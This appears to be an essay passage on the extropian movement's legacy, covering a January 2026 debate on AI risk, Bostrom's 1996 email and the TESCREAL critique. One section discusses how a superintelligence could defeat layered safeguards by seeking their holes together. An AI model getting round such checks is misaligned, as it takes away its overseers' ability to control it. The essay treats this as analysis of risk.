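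A reader of More's August essay noted that American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985, but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. That is a fall from about 2.1 to 1.7 per cent a year while computers came into wide use. A reply agreed that there was no sign yet of faster growth, but added that many believers expect a sudden break, which an earlier trend would not reveal. The figures also end two years before ChatGPT. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues more generally that the idea of runaway self-improvement "rests on implausible growth assumptions".

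In *A conversation with Max More*, Giulio Prisco wrote that he used to think the extropians' timetables far too hopeful, but recent AI had made him more optimistic. His old friend More had become more cautious. More doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence or cure ageing soon, and he recommended cryonics, which he now calls biostasis, as a backup for people who might die before ageing is cured.

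Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, continues the noisier optimism of the 1990s. It is an online movement that began in 2022 and wants AI developed as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote as "Beff Jezos" and called his chip company Extropic, an adjective that More had used since the 1990s. Verdon takes the physics more literally than More did, and argues that life, markets and machines all arise because matter tends to organise itself to capture and use more energy. Even if he is right, it does not follow that people ought to help this process, just as the past growth of intelligence did not show that it ought to continue.

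The investor Marc Andreessen named "Beff Jezos" as a patron saint in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), along with Friedrich Hayek, David Friedman and Julian Simon, three thinkers More had also relied on. Andreessen wrote that "our enemy is the Precautionary Principle" and that it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. More had made much the same argument in 2004, using chlorinated water and X-rays as examples. Andreessen may not have read him, since free-market writers had made the point for years. Andreessen also listed "existential risk" among the ideas he was fighting, so his side and the people who warn of that risk both now use language inherited from the extropians.

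### Four old friends, January 2026

On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met on Zoom, without a moderator, to argue about AI. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited the public to hear "four longtime friends" and promised better questions, "not reassurances". Two accounts of the recording give most of the detail. Prisco, who says he belongs to the "hardline pro-AI camp", wrote one in Mindplex. The other is an unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), which is fuller but less certain.

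More asked whether Yudkowsky's warning applied only to today's language models. Yudkowsky said it applied to any "black box", meaning a system whose makers cannot see how it reaches its decisions. More could not see why many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with "a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" is as dangerous as an AI with one. That is a reason to doubt that complicated goals will be safer than simple ones, but it does not show that none of the thousand would be friendly, which was closer to More's question.

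More also said that language models had done nothing truly novel. AI systems contradicted this claim that November, when they produced the proof of VP ≠ VNP that Scott Aaronson described.

Sandberg took a position between them. He preferred safety engineers' Swiss cheese model, in which every safeguard has holes but a danger has to get through all the safeguards. If five independent safeguards each miss one attack in ten, only one in 100,000 gets through. He conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail. A superintelligence that looked for the holes would also make the safeguards fail together, so their failure rates could no longer be multiplied. Sandberg added that natural selection had "totally lost control" of human beings, with rich results, and that something similar might happen with AI. The comparison supports Yudkowsky's case at least as well, because people would now be in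 natural selection's position, losing control of what they had made.

Vita-More wanted what she called bilateral alignment, in which people and machines each give some weight to the other's preferences. Her Human+ AI Project describes the paperclip story on its page as a weak foundation that ignores feedback and oversight and treats a possibility as a certainty. She pointed out that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades but were still "not aligned". But Yudkowsky worries about a mind that could overpower everyone else, and none of the four could do that to the other three.

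The sharpest exchange repeated the quarrel with Joy, with Yudkowsky now on Joy's side. More said that everyone alive was dying of ageing and that AGI might prevent this, so blocking AGI would also cause deaths. He thought only a worldwide authoritarian government could enforce a ban. Under Yudkowsky's plan, if the United States and China agreed to a ban and North Korea did not, the two countries would bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons. He would count the result a success if humanity survived, even if it meant war. Sandberg thought treaties had more force than people suppose, but noted that AI was becoming smaller and more efficient, which made it harder to monitor than uranium enrichment.

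Yudkowsky said they differed about facts and predictions but had much the same values. This is mostly right about deaths from ageing. Even if only living people count, as in Bostrom's calculation, a year's delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. On those terms, someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone should accept a delay of decades, while someone who thinks the risk is tiny should accept hardly any. But in 2000 More had written that survival was not enough, and had attributed his disagreement with Joy to values as well as facts.

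More's own forecasts weaken his argument that a ban on AI would lead to more deaths from ageing. That argument holds only if AI would otherwise have cured ageing, and he doubts that present systems will do so soon. If he is right, pausing them for ten years would lead to few additional deaths. It would also prevent little danger, since he does not expect them to become superintelligent.

Yudkowsky was more hopeful about uploading, one of the oldest extropian plans. Sandberg, who has long studied it, suggested it as another route to superintelligence. Yudkowsky said that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people might get there by altering one of their number at a time and watching what happened. They would at least start out human, and after each change the others could check whether the altered person was still friendly.

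## Disputes over what the extropians left behind

The four friends disagreed about AI, but none of them thought the old extropian hopes were bad. Since the 1990s, other people have thought they were, including some who had tried the list themselves.

### The people left behind

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel joined the extropian mailing list in about 1995 and suggested that compassion was an ethical universal. A few subscribers insulted him and others answered with arguments from Ayn Rand, then they returned to their earlier discussion. Goertzel did not subscribe when his thirty-day free trial ended. In September 2000 he wrote *The Extropian Creed*, in which he accused the movement of not caring what happened to people who could not keep up.

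His main evidence was a 1993 exchange between Hans Moravec and the writer Mark Dery. Dery had asked how robots would affect society and the economy. Moravec thought this largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had occurred for as long as life had existed, and that in the long run only what was left over mattered. He asked whether anyone now minds that the dinosaurs are extinct. Dery said he would not compare failed reptiles with the people at the bottom of society, and Moravec replied that he would.

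Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. Even so, Moravec's answer conflates a forecast with a value judgement. Robots may outcompete people, as he predicted, but no forecast could show that only the winners matter. In his book *Robot* (1999), by contrast, Moravec suggested taxing automated companies to pay everyone a pension.

Goertzel had better evidence in how seldom extropians argued that free markets and fast technology do more for the poor than governments do. He thought this libertarian argument wrong but plausible, and wondered why they didn't make it more often. His friend Alexander Chislenko once told him, only half joking, that people who could not pay for air should suffocate. Yet Goertzel concluded that Chislenko, who died that summer, was much better than his philosophy. Chislenko had little money, gave his ideas away online and was unfailingly kind to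 young researchers.

Max More wrote that the extropian superman would "exude benevolence", which Goertzel found oddly understated. More also disliked other people's accounts of the movement's politics, and in January 2002 he complained that Hughes's history was still slanted after Hughes had removed several mistakes. By then More had stopped requiring extropians to support markets, and Bostrom was listing wider inequality among the risks that transhumanists must take "very seriously". The charge of indifference fits Moravec's remarks and much of the early mailing list, but it fits the later movement less well.

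Goertzel still thought people should read the extropians, who had considered some parts of the future more thoroughly than almost anyone. He was glad that they were a fringe group and unlikely ever to have much power.

### A religion without God

People were calling the extropians a cult by 1996. That August, More came across the "frustrating" accusation again in a HotWired discussion and promised to write a reply that afternoon. In 2013 a writer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies answered that a cult cuts its members off from the world and has leaders who demand obedience. The extropians do not fit that description. Subscribers publicly criticized More's definition of extropy, and he often conceded.

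The comparison with religion is harder to dismiss. More himself had wanted transhumanism to serve some of the functions of a religion. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism and later left that too, describes the parallels in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Believers hope for immortality and an end to suffering, and they expect to build a heaven in space. The singularity resembles the Rapture, an AI catastrophe resembles the last judgement, and cryonics offers resurrection. Goertzel had made a different comparison, to both religion and Marxism. He thought extropianism, like them, gave people a few simple certainties in place of the confusion of ordinary life.

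Max More denies that transhumanists are looking for paradise. He made this argument in reply to the philosopher Don Ihde in Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, and in a later talk he contrasted a fixed state of perfection with progress that never stops. This is a real difference from the Christian heaven, though it may not matter much to people who expect to live forever in space.

A belief's resemblance to religious faith does not show that it is false. People take both antibiotics and quack remedies because they want to get well, and only evidence can show which ones work. Some extropians took evidence seriously, in ways that an inflexible faith would not have allowed. Hanson wanted them to bet on their claims, forecasts in *Extropy* gave dates that readers could check, and Yudkowsky publicly abandoned the belief on which he had built his plans.

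Other extropian beliefs are harder to disprove. A cryonicist can always say that revival will take another century, and no observation before then could prove otherwise. A singularity predicted without a date can't be disproved either. The critics have a point about these beliefs, since a believer never has to admit being wrong.

### The message of August 1996

In August 1996 subscribers were arguing about whether to state unwelcome opinions bluntly. Bostrom, then a student in London, wrote that he had always liked speaking in an uncompromisingly objective way, and that the more repugnant a logically correct statement sounded, the more it appealed to him. His example was a crude sentence saying that black people are less intelligent than white people. He took it to be about IQ and said he might be wrong about the facts. He wrote that most people would hear it as an expression of hatred, which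 he spelled out using a racial slur. He thought it "laudable" to accustom people to offensive truths but warned that anyone who did so might suffer for it.

Sarah Marr replied that nobody can be uncompromisingly objective and also choose words to repel. Fred Moulton objected to offering the sentence as an example of a truth, and suggested that people who wanted to practise on offensive truths should pick some about themselves. Another subscriber, Sunah Cherwin, pointed out that more exact words were available. On 26 August Bostrom answered that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part" of his language. Four days later he was still defending the sentence, arguing that a statement about a group need not apply to every member. Eric Watt Forste told him that anyone who insists on wording that is easy to misread will run into trouble, but said he did not mind discussing the statistics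 without the emotional baggage.

Bostrom's critics objected mostly to his wording and logic. Only Moulton among them questioned whether the claim was true, and there were good reasons to doubt it. American surveys found different average test scores for different racial groups, but the cause can't be inferred from the averages alone. Schooling, illness and poverty all affect test results, and scores for whole populations rose during the twentieth century much faster than genes could have changed.

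Extropians also drew criticism over race at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where they had sent new students a packet attacking affirmative action. In April 2001 Chris Lass, who had received one, defended it as an argument that the university degraded women and minorities by holding them to a lower standard. Scott (2001), in *Extropian Lies*, replied that there was no lower standard, because about 85 per cent of all applicants were qualified. This reply answers the charge that MIT admitted unqualified people, but does not explain how MIT chose among qualified applicants.

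In 2002, More believed that racist or nationalist kinds of transhumanism might appear. He wanted to build up the "pro-freedom" kind so that the institute would not need "unsavory" allies. But he did not rule out narrow, tactical alliances with transhumanists who cared less about freedom, if the movement's opponents became strong enough.

Bostrom's message had been in the public archive for 26 years when, on 9 January 2023, he published *Apology for an Old Email*. He explained that he had heard someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material and wanted to publish the worst of his own first. He called the message disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and recalled apologising within 24 hours of sending it. His later messages are consistent with an early apology for the slur, but they show that he kept defending the rest of what he wrote.

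The new apology caused a second argument. Bostrom wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care was deeply unfair and could lead to differences in cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his field, and left that question to others. He also said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word, but favoured wide choice for parents who use genetic screening. Some readers thought that a man apologising for a racist message should have rejected the genetic claim outright or not raised it. Although he had given an opinion in 1996, his defenders could say that he was now declining to give one on a subject he had not studied.

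An Oxford spokesperson told Cherwell, a student newspaper, that the university was investigating and condemned the views "in the strongest terms possible". One student said the affair had tainted her time there. The investigation ended on 10 August 2023. In the extract Bostrom has published, the investigators wrote that they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. They were judging Bostrom in 2023, which settles little about the list in 1996, where a student could present such a sentence as a model of clear thinking and expect some readers to appreciate it.

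### Seven ideologies in one word

Torres had come across the message too, and made it the starting point for a series of essays. In *Longtermism and Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, Torres distinguishes two charges: that the movement's ideas descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that its members have held racist and similar views or associated with people who did.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then broadened the criticism. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven sets of ideas that they consider a single bundle, and in April 2024 they published a paper about the bundle in the journal *First Monday*.

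| | Central idea | Connection with the extropians |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond their biological limits | Extropianism was one version of it |
| Extropianism | More's principles | |
| Singularitarianism | The singularity is coming, and people should help it along | An extropian, Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 |
| Cosmism | People will merge with machines and remake the universe | Goertzel published its manifesto in 2010, ten years after his attack on the extropians |
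| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky founded LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Bostrom influenced it, but its founders were Oxford philosophers with no background on the list |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | It draws on Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* |

According to the page on the paper from DAIR, Gebru's research institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the drive to build AGI comes from a set of values rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that the old prejudices remain widespread among the people building it. The evidence is much better for the historical claim about where these values came from than for the moral claim about the people who hold them now.

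### Shared people, shared money

A few people do recur across the seven headings. Bostrom and Yudkowsky each belong under several, and both founded institutions. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of the paper, also traces the funding. The effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist later convicted of fraud, invested $500 million in Anthropic.

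A family tree of these ideologies can be misleading in its details. The guide's timeline has Yudkowsky founding the Singularity Institute with Peter Thiel's money, but Brian Atkins provided the initial funding. Cosmism fits awkwardly in the tree, since its chief author had called for people to oppose the extropians' politics "with great vigor". The guide also says that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies.

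A larger problem is that the goal of building general-purpose AI is older than the TESCREAL bundle. In 1955 the researchers who launched AI as a field already hoped for machines capable of the most advanced human thought, and I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion ten years later. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out many other strands in the field's history. Torres answered that there is good reason to be upset, and that the framework is new and more scholars are using it, but this does not address the omitted history. Commercial motives would also have drawn investors to general-purpose AI even without extropian ideas.

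In *Effective Altruism* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, calls the effective altruism movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She argues that transhumanists found in the late 1990s that libertarian politics and boundless optimism put people off. In her account, they then presented their technologies first as ways to save lives and later as dangers that only careful experts could manage, but they still wanted the same technologies.

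Her documents show real continuity between transhumanism and effective altruism. In 2002, years before effective altruism had a name, the Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey compared the years of healthy life that a cure for ageing would add with the years that feeding the starving would add, and concluded that most of the effort should go to curing ageing. Both arguments are about finding the best use of a fixed sum of money, an approach that effective altruists later made familiar.

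The Trojan horse comparison implies deliberate concealment, but Yudkowsky gave up the project he had planned since his teens when he turned to safety, and his messages from the years around that turn read like those of someone changing his mind. Bostrom had asked about nanotechnological disaster on the list in 1997, when no foundation money was available for the subject. Effective altruists have also paid for a great many malaria nets, a large expense if the purpose were only to disguise other aims.

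### Eugenics and extinction

Transhumanism is linked to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom prefers to emphasise other predecessors, including the eighteenth-century materialist La Mettrie, who described man as a collection of springs. Both influences are real, but each side has chosen the predecessors that suit its argument.

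Neither choice shows whether people should now be free to improve themselves. Francis Galton, who coined "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and Gebru and Torres would presumably not want researchers to stop using them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to their own claims, tracing their talk of millenarian faith to Christian arguments of the early and mid twentieth century. If ancestry could refute an idea, this would count against Torres as well.

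Eugenics was monstrous mainly because it used force. From 1909 until 1979, California sterilised people it considered unfit. Extropians opposed state control over anyone's body, and on this they disagreed almost completely with the eugenicists. The critics' stronger argument is that even without force, parents may feel they have to select for intelligence if enough others do, and a society that treats intelligence as the measure of a life may value disabled people less. The 1996 message suggests that this worry had some basis.

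Torres goes further and accuses the bundle's supporters of welcoming human extinction. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) describes two ways digital successors might take over from people. People might upload themselves, or they might build AIs that simply replace them. Some people favour the second option, a view close to Moravec's. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out, and in June 2025 Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco about a "worthy successor" to humankind.

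Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have ever met. To call his hopes for uploading a form of extinction, Torres has to show that uploading kills. Torres argues that an uploaded mind could be copied like any other computer file. If two copies were both the same person and one died, that person would be both alive and dead, which is impossible. Torres concludes that the copies are not the person, and that uploading is therefore suicide.

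An extropian can reply that the contradiction appears only if both copies have to be identical with the original. The copies might instead be two people who each remember the same earlier life. Derek Parfit thought that people have reason to care about this kind of continuity, even without strict identity. Torres may still be right that the original is gone. But someone who rejects Torres's argument and uploads is trying to survive, and a critic who calls this wanting extinction assumes that people don't survive uploading, which is the point in dispute.

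A third meaning of the charge is that the project would kill everyone, whatever its supporters want. Torres believes this and has called for a moratorium on AI research. On that point Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than to most people in the industry.

### A family quarrel

Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives the fairest assessment of the label. Brennan thinks it is useful for explaining premises that people in Silicon Valley take for granted, such as that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence should spread through space. In the same way, a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. But it is a mistake to treat everyone who accepts some of the premises as a believer in all seven ideologies. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no wish to become posthuman.

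Torres regards the fight between Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen as a family dispute. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house, but nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old with the attack. He had cited Yudkowsky's influence, and his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky condemned the attack and said that "only law can prevent extinction". Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult". The same accusation annoyed More in 1996, and it now passes between two groups that both use the extropians' ideas.

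But the label covers both someone who would bomb data centres to stop AI and someone who wants no restrictions on it, so it is a poor guide to what either will do. Whether to treat their views as one ideology or several depends on the purpose of the grouping. The shared premises may matter most to a historian, while a legislator has to choose between the two policies.

Although James Hughes has long criticized extropian politics, he and Eli Sennesh have argued that the TESCREAL account is a conspiracy theory that lumps incompatible philosophies together. They returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) and want a left-wing futurism. "Conspiracy" is too strong a word for a claim about overlapping friends and funders, since most of that overlap is on the public record.

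In September 2025 More also published "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism", directed at the journalist Matt Taibbi and the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty. Neither writes from Gebru and Torres's position, and hostility to transhumanism clearly no longer comes from only one political side.

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues that technology billionaires use a dream of salvation to excuse themselves from dealing with present problems, and that much of the dream is bad science. His case against settling Mars is strong, because the planet has poisonous soil, dangerous radiation and almost no air. He was just as doubtful about superintelligence, but AI's progress since the book came out has made it much harder to dismiss confidently.

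Gebru and Torres's best argument about AI does not depend on where the ideas behind AI came from, and Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of it. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a particular job, but nobody can list everything an AGI is supposed to do, so nobody can test it properly. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a model that Meta offered as a general scientific assistant in 2022 and withdrew after three days because it produced authoritative-sounding nonsense. Developers can still test for particular dangers, but those tests miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

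### What the archive could settle

Some of these disputes are about facts that a reader could check. Bostrom's first apology, if he sent it to the list, should be among the messages of late August 1996. The archive could also show how often subscribers made claims about race, who objected and who kept quiet. So far critics and defenders have mostly quoted a handful of its roughly 256,000 messages, which proves that such views appeared but not how common they were. Testing Gleiberman's Trojan horse claim would take evidence such as private letters or minutes in which transhumanists planned to hide their aims. More's copies of the list from 1991 to 1996 would help show what people believed before they had a public audience to impress.

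No message can establish whether an upload of Chislenko would have been the same person, or whether Moravec was wrong to care only about what remains.
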